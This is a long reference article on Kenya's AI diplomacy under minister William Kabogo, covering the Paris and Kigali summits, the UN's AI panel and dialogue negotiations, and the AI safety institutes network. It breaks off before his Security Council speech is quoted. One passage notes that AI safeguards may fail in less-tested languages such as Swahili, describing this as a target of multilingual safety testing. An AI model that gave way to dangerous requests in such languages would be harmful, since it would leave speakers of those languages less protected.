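# Kenya's positions at international AI summits and forums under William Kabogo

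## Who speaks for Kenya on AI, and where it stood in January 2025

Since 2023, governments have held a series of international summits on how to manage artificial intelligence (AI), and the United Nations has also taken up the subject. Kenyan officials have signed summit declarations and sponsored and negotiated UN texts. They have also argued that the Global South, a political grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, should have more say in writing the rules. William Kabogo has been Kenya's minister for digital affairs since 17 January 2025. He is one of several people who speak for the country on AI abroad, and others often do so in his place.

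### Kabogo's office

Kabogo's full title is Cabinet Secretary for Information, Communications and the Digital Economy. A Cabinet Secretary is Kenya's equivalent of a minister, chosen by the president and approved by parliament. Kabogo came to the job from politics and business, having served as governor of Kiambu County and member of parliament for Juja. President William Ruto named him in a December 2024 reshuffle to replace Margaret Ndung'u, who had held the post only briefly (Techweez, 2024). MPs approved him on 16 January 2025, and he took the oath the next day (Kimani, 2025, *CSs Kagwe, Kabogo and Kinyanjui sworn in at State House*).

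Ruto's instructions to Kabogo were about digital infrastructure, not AI. He told Kabogo that his responsibility was 100,000 kilometres of fibre-optic network, according to the Office of the President of Kenya's *Kabogo, Kinyanjui, and Kagwe Take Oath of Office*. Ruto's prepared remarks, *Swearing-In for the Three Newly Appointed Cabinet Secretaries* (Ruto, 2025), also emphasise fibre and local digital hubs and do not mention AI.

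At the handover, Musalia Mudavadi, who had been running the ministry temporarily, asked Kabogo to lead on responsible use of AI and social media. Mudavadi wanted a national conversation "so that we all know the rules of game" (Kisia, 2025, *Kabogo takes over as ICT CS*). Kabogo's own pledges that day were domestic. He promised to digitise his ministry and then the rest of government, create a framework for social media use, and protect Kenyans' data, according to the Kenya News Agency's *Kabogo pledges to drive Kenya’s digital transformation agenda*.

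Kabogo was still minister in late August 2026, when he went on Inooro TV to answer critics of his technical qualifications. "I was not made CS to write code or do programming," he said, according to Citizen Digital's *‘My Job is not to write code or program computers’* (2026). He described his job as coordinating people and resources, leaving the technical work to the ministry's professionals. Kihaki's *Govt steps up safety against cybersecurity and data privacy*, from around October 2026, still refers to him as minister, and no news of his leaving has followed.

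### The envoy, the foreign ministry and the UN mission

Philip Thigo is Kenya's Special Envoy on Technology, in effect its chief technology diplomat. Ruto gave him the post in March 2024, and the Internet Governance Forum's *Ambassador Philip Thigo* describes it as the first of its kind in Africa. ECOSOC's biography, *H.E. Mr. Philip Thigo* (2025), places him in the Office of the President, while Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* places his office in both the presidency and the State Department for Foreign Affairs. Either way, he works outside Kabogo's ministry. He deals with companies as well as governments. Lusige's *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation* (2026) reports that he met the leadership of the AI developer Anthropic in Silicon Valley in July 2026.

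The division of roles between the envoy and the ministry is also unclear at home. Kabogo's ministry launched Kenya's national AI strategy, but The Standard's *Kenya's tech envoy named to 2025 Apolitical global AI leaders list* credits Thigo with leading its creation.

Mudavadi was Prime Cabinet Secretary, a senior coordinating post in Ruto's cabinet, and Cabinet Secretary for Foreign and Diaspora Affairs when he handed over to Kabogo. He spoke at the Kigali AI summit that April. Korir Sing'oei, the Principal Secretary for Foreign Affairs, was the department's top official under him.

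The fourth voice is Kenya's permanent mission to the UN in New York, where diplomats negotiate the wording of resolutions. Ambassador Ekitela Lokaale headed it in 2025, and Tony Oweke, an economic adviser there, was Kenya's lead negotiator on AI.

One news story gives a fair idea of how the work is divided. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. *Kenya leads Global South to historic UN Consensus on AI Governance*, Wanja's report for the state broadcaster KBC, quotes Thigo, Lokaale and Oweke and gives Sing'oei's view, but does not mention Kabogo. When a headline says "Kenya" is demanding something on AI, it is therefore worth checking which office spoke, because the ministry that would carry out AI policy at home may have had little to do with the wording.

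### What a summit declaration is

The summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government gathered ministers, companies and researchers to discuss the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Twenty-eight countries, including Kenya, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of serious and even catastrophic harm from such systems. South Korea and Britain hosted the follow-up in Seoul in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration there, and Kenya signed a broader statement by ministers. The third summit produced the Paris Statement and was held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, less than a month after Kabogo became a minister.

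The procedure for summit declarations is much the same each time. The host circulates a draft, diplomats negotiate it in the weeks before the meeting, and governments decide whether to let the host list them as supporters. The declarations are not treaties and set no penalties, and no court or inspectorate checks whether signatories do what they endorsed. Kenya's parliament must approve a treaty before the government can ratify it, and a ratified treaty becomes part of Kenyan law, but neither rule applies to a summit declaration.

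A signature on a non-binding text is weak evidence of what a government will do. But governments first agree on shared phrases about safety, inclusion or access to computing power in these texts, and negotiators carry those phrases into later documents. A country in Kenya's position that wants a different emphasis therefore has a reason to join the negotiations early.

### The G77 and China

In UN negotiations, by contrast, Kenya often speaks for a bloc. The G77 is a group of developing countries that formed in 1964 with 77 members and now has 134. China usually sides with the group but doesn't regard itself as an ordinary member, which is why the phrase "the G77 and China" is used. The chair rotates every year, and the country holding it can leave particular subjects to other delegations. Iraq held the chair in 2025, while Kenya negotiated for the group on AI.

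The bloc makes up more than two thirds of the General Assembly's 193 member states. That majority alone does not settle much on AI, because the Assembly has tried to pass its main AI texts by consensus and a vote would defeat the purpose. But the bloc's negotiator represents most of the world's governments in talks with the United States and the European Union.

The G77 includes India, Saudi Arabia and small island states as well as most of Africa, and its common position has to be one they can all accept. A Kenyan diplomat who speaks for the G77 is therefore presenting a compromise among these governments, which can't simply be read as Kenya's own view.

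### What Kenya had already done

Kabogo inherited a record built mostly in the fifteen months before he took office. Kenyan officials and newspapers often cite it, sometimes inaccurately.

The best-documented item is the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. It promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. Wanja lists provisions that mattered to poorer countries, including technology transfer and help in building skills. Press reports differ on the resolution's number. Wanja gives A/RES/78/266, but the UN's catalogue lists it as A/RES/78/265.

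Kenya was one of many states that supported the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 other states backed the text, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The draft's catalogue entry, which has the same title (UN General Assembly, 2024), lists 55 original sponsors, including Kenya and nine other African states. China joined later, in the second wave of sponsors. Kenya's early sponsorship suggests that it was comfortable backing an American-led text before doing so became safe. The resolution is non-binding, as DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) pointed out.

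Thigo had joined the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI earlier, in October 2023, when the Secretary-General appointed 39 experts, six of them African by Opoku's count, to propose how the world might govern AI. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), recommended, among other things, an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, both of which the Assembly took up in 2025. Members served in a personal capacity, and Thigo joined five months before Ruto made him envoy, so Opoku is generous in listing the seat among positions that "Kenya secured". Still, Kenya's chief technology diplomat had helped write the proposals that its mission would later negotiate.

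The Global Digital Compact is a UN agreement on internet access, data and AI that world leaders adopted on 22 September 2024. Kenya "co-facilitated negotiations" for it alongside Sweden, according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*. If that were right, Kenya would have had a major role, because co-facilitators are the two ambassadors whom the General Assembly's president picks to run a negotiation and write the draft.

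UN records show that other countries, not Kenya, held this role. Rwanda and Sweden started the process in October 2022, according to the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. A letter from the General Assembly's president names the ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, appointed on 10 October 2023 (UN General Assembly, 2023). The United Nations' *An Open, Safe & Secure Digital Future for All* names the same two countries for the negotiations that led to the final text.

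The newspaper may have been thinking of a different major digital negotiation at the UN, which Kenya did co-facilitate. This was the review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN effort from the early 2000s to spread digital technology. On 20 January 2025, three days after Kabogo's oath, the General Assembly's president appointed Lokaale and the Lithuanian ambassador to settle the procedure for the review, according to a letter from the UN General Assembly (2025). Sing'oei announced the news in Kenya, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Kenyan Ambassador Erastus Lokaale Appointed to Lead UN Panel*. In April the Assembly's president appointed Lokaale and Albania's ambassador to co-facilitate the review itself, according to the UN General Assembly's *Letter dated 24 April 2025 from the President of the General Assembly* (2025).

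### The network of AI safety institutes

In November 2024 Kenya became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, alongside Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was the only African founder, and the only founder that had not signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months earlier. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Kenya had not yet set one up when it joined.

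The network met for the first time in San Francisco. Its members compare methods for testing AI models, share research and try to agree on how to interpret the results. They have no power to approve a model or keep one off the market. In one joint exercise led by Singapore, members tested how well models' safeguards held up in ten languages, including Swahili. This matters to Kenya, where people speak Swahili, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in a language its developers tested less.

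Opoku calls the network the primary mechanism for international coordination on the science of AI safety. That was a reasonable description in late 2024, but its two most powerful members soon changed course. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name too, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The technical work continued, with a narrower focus on how to measure what AI systems can do.

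### Nairobi, January 2025

Kenya did not yet have a finished national AI strategy when Kabogo took office. Consultations had begun in April 2024, and his ministry launched the Kenya National AI Strategy 2025–2030 on 27 March 2025. Its central international aim is for Kenya to become "a regional leader in AI research, innovation, and commercialization", as quoted by Opoku, who runs an index of African AI governance and plainly admires Kenya's approach. The strategy also ties Kenya's plans to the African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024 and to global frameworks, which Opoku interprets as a bid to be a bridge between the continent and the wider world. Most of the strategy deals with domestic work on data, local research and infrastructure, including data centres for high-performance computing. Regional leadership was still an ambition at that point, and by Opoku's count Kenya was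 the sixteenth African country to launch a strategy.

More than 120 people from government, business, universities and civil society met in Nairobi on 28 and 29 January 2025 to discuss a draft AI Statement of Principles, according to Musumba in *Kenya Sets Stage for AI Leadership with Landmark AI Convening*, written for the Kenyan technology policy group KICTANet. The draft was built around safety, security, inclusivity and trustworthiness. Thigo gave the keynote and called for AI models that reflect Kenya's languages and cultures. Kabogo's ministry sent Mary Kerema, its Secretary for ICT and E-Government, who wanted homegrown systems suited to national priorities. Musumba does not mention Kabogo, who was eleven days into the job.

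British and Kenyan representatives held side meetings on joint research and training, and participants discussed how a planned AI Challenge Fund might pay for projects under a UK–Kenya partnership. They also discussed Kenya's work with France on the coming Paris summit, where a University of Nairobi waste-management project was due to be shown.

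## The Paris and Kigali summits, February to April 2025

Kabogo and Thigo led Kenya's delegation to the AI Action Summit in Paris. Kenya had already taken part, along with Mauritania, Senegal, South Africa and Togo, in the working groups and steering committees that prepared the summit, according to TechTrendsKE's *CS Kabogo, Amb. Thigo Lead Kenyan Delegation as France AI Summit Begins*. French officials told reporters that their talks with African governments had inspired the summit's main spending project, a fund for AI in the public interest. That is the host's account, and it doesn't show which lines of the final texts, if any, came from Kenya.

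France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, which drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Britain had capped its 2023 summit at 100 people and devoted it to safety. The main subjects in Paris were investment, wider use of AI, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by the Washington think tank CSIS. This agenda was much closer than Britain's to what Kenya wanted from AI at home.

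### What Kenya signed in Paris

Kenya is one of 58 countries that signed the Paris Statement, according to the copy published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The European Union and the African Union Commission also signed, bringing the total to 60 signatories. MLex's *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China* (2025) gives the same figures. CSIS counts 61 and Reporters Without Borders 62, perhaps because a few governments joined late.

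The Statement has six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs and growth
- sustainability for people and the planet
- international cooperation on governance

The signatories announced a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use. They set no deadlines and pledged no money. Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* welcomes the mention of information integrity but criticises the lack of concrete measures to protect it.

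The Statement's passage on the United Nations was probably the most useful to Kenya. In it, participants reaffirmed their commitment to start the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, the two bodies whose terms Kenya would negotiate for the G77 later that year. The Statement also recognised the need to help developing countries build AI capacity and cited the African Union's AI strategy.

Kenya signed a second text in Paris, the Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest. Ten countries adopted it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted*: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. Kenya's choice to join this small group was more deliberate than its choice to join 57 other countries in signing the main Statement.

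The Charter's principles are openness, accountability, and participation with transparency. Its signatories wanted public alternatives to a market that a few companies dominate, and they agreed that AI should not be used where this is incompatible with human rights law. The Charter, whose full text the blog ozardiplo (2025) reposted, identifies a shortage of good, well-governed data as the main bottleneck for AI. It favours smaller models that serve local needs and use less data and power. Kenyan officials tend to put more weight on compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run models, as Mudavadi did in Kigali two months later.

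The ten governments gave themselves until 30 June 2025 to identify what each would contribute and where they would work together, while the Statement included no such deadline.

### Current AI

The fund that French officials had described became Current AI, a non-profit foundation that makes grants for public-interest projects. Fortune (2025) reported that it started with $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists the French government, Google, Salesforce and the MacArthur Foundation among the foundation's backers.

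Kabogo and Thigo later wrote that Kenya had "pledged to support this initiative", alongside Chile, Finland, Germany and Nigeria. Kenya's support was more likely political than financial. Inquirer's *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership*, an AFP report, names those four countries and France as government funders but not Kenya, though the list may be incomplete.

In mid-2026 Current AI gave its first grants, worth $3.2 million, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages and tools for auditing AI systems. The grants came to less than 1% of the foundation's commitments, which were still only a little over $400 million. Ayah Bdeir, its chief executive, rejected the idea that scale is always the right measure,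 calling it "the Big Tech paradigm".

### Kabogo and Thigo's account of the summit

After the summit, Kabogo and Thigo published *Kenya must take lead in shaping the future of AI* (2025) in Nation.Africa. The article is the fullest statement of Kabogo's views on AI diplomacy from his first months in office, though readers can't separate his ideas from Thigo's because the two share the byline.

They wrote that three principles had guided Kenya in Paris. Local relevance meant building AI for Kenyan needs such as rural healthcare and farming. Inclusivity meant that all Kenyans should benefit, whatever their income or status. Sustainability meant limiting AI's environmental damage and using the technology to pursue the UN's development goals. To act on these principles, they promised investment in datasets, green energy, talent, open-source tools and "Sovereign AI capabilities", which they did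 not define.

Kabogo and Thigo wrongly wrote in their article that over 100 countries had endorsed the Paris Statement, when 58 had. They probably confused attendance with endorsement, since participants from over 100 countries had gathered in Paris, according to the Statement's opening. The error makes the summit look less divided than it was, and the article also omits the American and British refusals to sign.

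Their summary of the Statement also covers only four of its six priorities, leaving out market concentration and international cooperation on governance. The second omission is odd for a government that wants more say over global rules. They also shortened the priority on trustworthy AI to "open, transparent and ethical", dropping "safe, secure and trustworthy". They may have made these cuts only to fit a newspaper article, but the cuts fit the summit's general move away from safety.

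Kabogo and Thigo also reported a "pivotal conversation" with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. By their account, OpenAI committed to work with Kenyan technology hubs and startups on access to its tools, training and products for African needs. They gave no sum or date and did not name any hubs.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The two governments refused for different reasons. According to CSIS, a British spokesperson complained that the Statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on the harder questions of national security. Another spokesperson told Reuters that Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest. The United States gave no immediate explanation, but it reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance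 warned in his Paris speech that hasty regulation could kill AI.

Kenya signed the Paris statement alongside China but without the United States, less than a year after it had co-sponsored the American-led resolution at the UN. Kenya had backed similar language on inclusion and development both times, but the US government's view of such language had changed with the new administration.

Other critics thought the Statement was too weak on the dangers of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". CSIS slightly overstated the problem when it concluded that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents, since the signatories promised "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in the Statement and commended the work of the Bletchley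 and Seoul summits. But they agreed on nothing new about the most capable models, whose abilities had grown greatly since Bletchley.

Kabogo and Thigo claimed that Kenya was "leading efforts" in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to test models for bias and make them more accurate in Swahili and indigenous languages. Kenya was a member, but the claim that it led is harder to support because Singapore led the network's multilingual exercise.

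The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* reports that African languages are significantly under-represented in the training data of most commercial AI systems, which makes those systems less accurate and reliable in Africa. This is a safety problem when, for example, a health worker gets a wrong answer in Swahili.

The summit's critics were worried about a different danger, that people would lose control of very capable systems. A model can be fair and fluent in Swahili and still pose that danger. The two concerns overlap where a model's safeguards are weaker in Swahili. Kenya had signed the Bletchley Declaration and was well placed to press both, but in the article its minister and envoy pressed only the one more specific to Kenya.

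### Kigali: Mudavadi speaks for Kenya

The Paris signatories had named Kigali as one of the next places to follow up on their commitments. Rwanda's ICT ministry and its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a technology policy body, hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa there on 3 and 4 April 2025, in collaboration with the World Economic Forum. The organisers billed it as a chance for the continent to work out its own approach to AI, according to African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit* (2025). It drew 2,000 participants from 97 countries.

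Mudavadi represented Kenya at the Kigali summit, Etyang (2025) reported in The Star. *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa* (Gomera, 2025) also names him as the Kenyan speaker. Neither mentions Kabogo. Capital Business' *Africa unites for ICT growth at ITU RDF Nairobi* (2025) reports that Kabogo was in Nairobi on 7 April to open a regional forum of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. He could have attended both events, but his presence in Kigali is unconfirmed. At the forum, he promoted the new national AI strategy as a way to make Kenya a global hub for ethical and inclusive AI.

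Mudavadi drew on the same strategy in Kigali but spoke more about power and money. He urged African governments not to let fear determine their approach to AI, saying it "should not drive us out of town." He also wanted Kenya to spend part of its education budget, which he put at up to 600 billion shillings, on preparing young people to work with AI.

Mudavadi's case for Kenya as a base for AI rested on electricity, which data centres need in large amounts. He said that about 93% of the power on Kenya's grid was green, and told the summit that Kenya was investing heavily in data centres to relieve its shortage of compute. The percentage is attractive to companies that want clean power, but it does not show how much spare electricity Kenya has or how reliably it reaches users. Mudavadi also complained that African governments had made it expensive to invest in energy, and he called for incentives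 for solar, wind and geothermal projects.

At a summit whose main outcome was a promise of $60 billion, he also said that governments did not have enough resources to drive AI themselves and would have to "loosen up" and let private companies thrive.

### The Africa Declaration

Ministers and officials adopted the Africa Declaration on 4 April. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that promotes digital development, prepared the declaration with the Rwandan centre and Qhala, a Kenyan technology company, according to TechArena's *Global AI Summit Launches Africa's AI Declaration and $60B Innovation Fund* (2025). The full text, in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains commitments in seven areas.

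| Area | Main promises |
|---|---|
| Talent | AI education at all levels, stronger PhD programmes and an African AI Scientific Panel |
| Data | Shared open datasets and models, with rules on privacy and security |
| Compute | Computing centres across the continent under African control, with affordable access for researchers and startups |
| Market | Regional hubs for new companies and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI |
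| Investment | A $60 billion Africa AI Fund |
| Governance | National policies in line with the African Union's strategy, and rules for moving data across borders |
| Institutional cooperation | An Africa AI Council under Smart Africa's steering committee |

The Declaration is more specific than the Paris Statement about what its signatories want to build, and its language is firmer, with most of the promises beginning "we shall". On governance, where governments would have to change their own rules, the signatories mostly agreed to "support" or "promote" things. Apart from the fund, no promise has a stated budget, and none has a deadline.

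The proposed African panel would bring together African and diaspora experts to study AI's risks, opportunities and economic effects on the continent. It is separate from the UN's Scientific Panel. The African panel and the "sovereign" computing centres show that the signatories wanted a larger African role to include owning some of the computers and producing some of the evidence, as well as having a say in other people's rules.

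Press reports disagree about how many countries signed. The text lists 54 signatories, made up of 52 countries, the African Union and Smart Africa. Kenya is on the list, and the only African Union members missing from it are the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic. *African countries agree on $60B AI development fund*, Owili's report for KBC, counts all 54 signatories as African countries. *African Leaders Sign Landmark AI Declaration in Kigali, Pledge $60 Billion Fund* (Werner, 2025) counts all 55 African Union members, perhaps because the Union itself signed. Some accounts give 49 countries, three too few. The list does not name the people who signed, so it does not show who signed for Kenya.

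Critics doubted that the signatories could carry out the Declaration. *Africa and the AI race* (Africa Is a Country, 2025) points out that the Central African Republic signed even though only 7.1% of its people use the internet. In *Why It's Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025), the digital rights group CIPESA agreed with the summit's diagnosis and called the Declaration an important step, but said the event showed how far Africa lags behind in developing and using AI.

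Others asked where the builders, investors and outcomes were. CIO Africa's *Why GAISAfrica2025 Was Africa's AI Inflection Point* (2025), written by someone who works on digital projects in Africa, defends the summit but concedes that these are fair questions. The fund and the council are the easiest places to look for answers.

### The $60 billion fund

The signatories agreed that the fund would draw on public, private and philanthropic money and invest in infrastructure, African AI companies, training and research. They did not say who would pay how much, who would manage the fund or when it would open. The sum is 150 times what the foundation Current AI started with, and Current AI had named its main backers by its launch.

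The fund remained "largely on paper" nine months later, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). The article describes governments with little money to spare. Public debt across Africa averaged 66% of GDP in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. It also warns of corruption, citing earlier technology programmes that lost billions to opaque contracts and stalled projects. A Moroccan official was more hopeful, noting that the fund at least had a cost estimate.

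News Ghana wrongly lists the Democratic Republic of Congo among the signatories, but it is right in its main complaint that the Declaration contains no funding formula or timetable. There has been no news since of the fund opening.

*AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began implementing their AI 10 Billion Initiative in October 2026, starting with five countries. A month later Akinwumi Adesina, the bank's former president, proposed a new $10 billion fund for AI and other frontier technology, according to *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026). Both plans are separate from the $60 billion Kigali fund. Adesina's proposal would make little sense if African AI companies could already apply to that fund.

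### The Africa AI Council

The Africa AI Council has made more progress, and it gave Kabogo a continental role. Smart Africa announced the council in February 2025 and planned to present its 15 members in Kigali, according to TechAfrica News (2025). It named them only in November, after receiving more than 400 applications. AllAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025) lists Kabogo as one of seven ministers on the council, alongside those from Algeria, Chad, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe.

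The other eight members come from outside government and include African language and data researchers, as well as executives from Google, Microsoft and the French-owned telecoms company Orange. Including the executives fits Mudavadi's call to bring in the private sector. It is harder to reconcile with the Declaration's emphasis on sovereignty and "Africa-first" buying, because the council will advise governments on markets in which these companies sell.

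The council makes recommendations but cannot bind governments. It held its inaugural meeting on 24 January 2026, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Zerrouki appointed member of Africa AI Council* (2026). Its members first met in person a few weeks later, at a mobile industry trade fair in Barcelona. A Smart Africa director reported progress there on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, but Wolfenden's (2026) account of the meeting mentions no specific decisions.

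By December 2026 the council had six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. On 1 December Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched the AI Leaders Collective to help the groups. According to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026), it will bring in officials, researchers and companies for short projects, each on one question from a working group. The organisers have not yet announced dates for the first projects or explained how they will choose participants.

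## The United Nations in 2025: two new bodies and Kabogo's Security Council speech

In the spring of 2025, Kenyan diplomats in New York were negotiating the details of two new UN bodies on AI, a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. World leaders had agreed to create them in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, as the UN's advisory body had recommended, but had not agreed who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members or what the dialogue could decide. The General Assembly settled those questions on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote.

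### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), their main job is to write one report a year that brings together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can describe the evidence on AI and jobs, for example, but can't tell a government which law to pass. The Assembly gave the panel no power to test AI models or demand information from the companies that build them.

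The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. One of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country.

The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days, held alternately in Geneva and New York from 2026. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss subjects such as safety, human rights, open-source AI and how to make national rules compatible. They also discuss how to help developing countries gain skills and high-performance computing. The two co-chairs write a non-binding summary of each meeting. After the second Dialogue, in 2027, they will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. These will contribute to a review of the Compact, at which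 the Assembly may decide whether to continue the two bodies' mandates.

Neither body may deal with military AI, and neither has its own budget. The Assembly asked the UN's staff to support them from existing resources and invited donors to pay for travel. At the adoption meeting, a UN official estimated that some of the work would cost $60,000 to $100,000 a year from 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025). The official could not yet estimate the cost of the meetings.

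In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, Mishra and Manger (2025) welcome the resolution's clear mandates but worry that this reliance on donations could let technology companies gain political influence or privileged access to new markets.

### What the G77 asked for and what it got

Kenya negotiated the text for the G77 and China, though Iraq, as the group's chair, read out its formal statements. In one of these, on 14 March, before the first full draft appeared, the Group of 77 (2025) set out what it wanted, most of which is not in the final text.

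| Subject | G77 position in March | Resolution in August |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the Panel | A plenary of government representatives, with scientists in working groups | Independent experts, who update the Assembly up to twice a year |
| Choosing its leaders and members | Governments elect the leadership; no selection committee | The Secretary-General recommends members and the Assembly appoints them; members elect their own co-chairs |
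| Reports | Annual reports, quarterly digests and special reports | One annual report, with thematic briefs if needed |
| Training | Fellowships or training programmes | No fellowships; voluntary contributions for travel |
| Form of the Dialogue | One track for governments and another for everyone else | One plenary for all, with a high-level segment for governments |
| Location | A fixed place, separate from existing meetings | Geneva and New York in turn, alongside existing UN meetings |
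| Result | Policy recommendations, shared frameworks or similar outcomes | A co-chairs' summary, with consultations after the second Dialogue |

The main dispute was about who should control the science. The G77 argued that the Panel needed political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility, and that governments should therefore run it. The EU and Britain wanted experts independent of governments and largely got their way, which left developing countries with less control than they had asked for. This may still have been the better result for poorer countries, since a panel of officials would have struggled to publish anything a powerful member disliked.

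Iran's delegate complained at the adoption meeting that the G77's priorities had been "largely disregarded". Iraq, speaking for the group, called the text balanced but insisted that help with building capacity remained its first priority. The group secured geographical balance on the Panel and got computing capacity onto the Dialogue's agenda.

It also kept part of its demand for a more substantial outcome. An earlier draft provided for consultations on a separate resolution on AI governance, but negotiators dropped that provision in July, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The consultations on "common understandings" are a weaker version of the same idea, and the United States objected even to those.

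### Did Kenya lead the negotiations?

Kenyan officials described the outcome as a success for Kenyan diplomacy. Mwaniki (2025), in *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance*, quotes Lokaale on Kenya's "bridge-building role" and Thigo on making the Global South "a key architect" of AI governance. Mwaniki also reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said Kenya's contributions helped achieve unanimity.

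The ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica co-facilitated the talks. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes the negotiations as "led by Spain and Costa Rica" and does not mention Kenya. The best confirmation of Kenya's part from outside the country is the closing statement by the Group of 77 (2025), which thanked the Kenyan delegation for its "exemplary representation" over eight months. Diplomats give such praise freely, but the statement confirms that Kenya represented the group.

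The praise from Guterres is harder to confirm. Mwaniki quotes him calling the outcome "a significant step forward". According to the United Nations, that phrase also appears in a statement his spokesman issued on the day, where it refers to the two new bodies. Mwaniki does not quote him directly about Kenya. At the Dialogue's launch a month later, Guterres commended Costa Rica and Spain by name, but not Kenya (*Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*).

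Kenyan reports that all 193 member states agreed "unanimously" also overstate the agreement. No state called for a vote, but Argentina formally dissociated itself from the resolution, the United States rejected the references to gender and the UN's development goals, and the EU was "not entirely satisfied".

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiation as a whole, but Kenya still had a substantial role as leader of the largest side.

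Sources also disagree about who chaired the launch of the Dialogue on 25 September 2025. Citizen Digital's *Kenya takes centre stage in shaping Africa’s AI future* says Sing'oei did, but Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025) names the General Assembly's president, whom the resolution required as chair. Sing'oei may have chaired part of the meeting or a related event. Iraq again spoke for the G77.

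The consensus ended less than six months later, in February 2026, when the United States demanded a recorded vote on appointing the Panel's members and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Uruguay, by then speaking for the G77, regretted that a vote had been held. The Panel could start work, but without the support of the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

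### Kabogo at the Security Council

Kabogo had little visible part in the negotiations over resolution 79/325. He spoke instead at the Security Council, where South Korea, the Council's president that September, called an open debate on AI, in which countries outside the Council could speak. It was the Council's third formal meeting on the subject, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some members wanted the Council to follow new technology closely, while others, notably Russia, preferred to leave the subject to the General Assembly and specialist forums.

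On 24 September, the first day of the debate, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Kabogo spoke when the debate resumed the next afternoon and argued for almost the opposite. The speech is the fullest statement of his position on AI that he has made abroad without a co-author. The quotations below come from the transcript in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council on Artificial intelligence and international peace*. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, which is not an official record and contains errors such as "inability" where Kabogo almost certainly said "instability".

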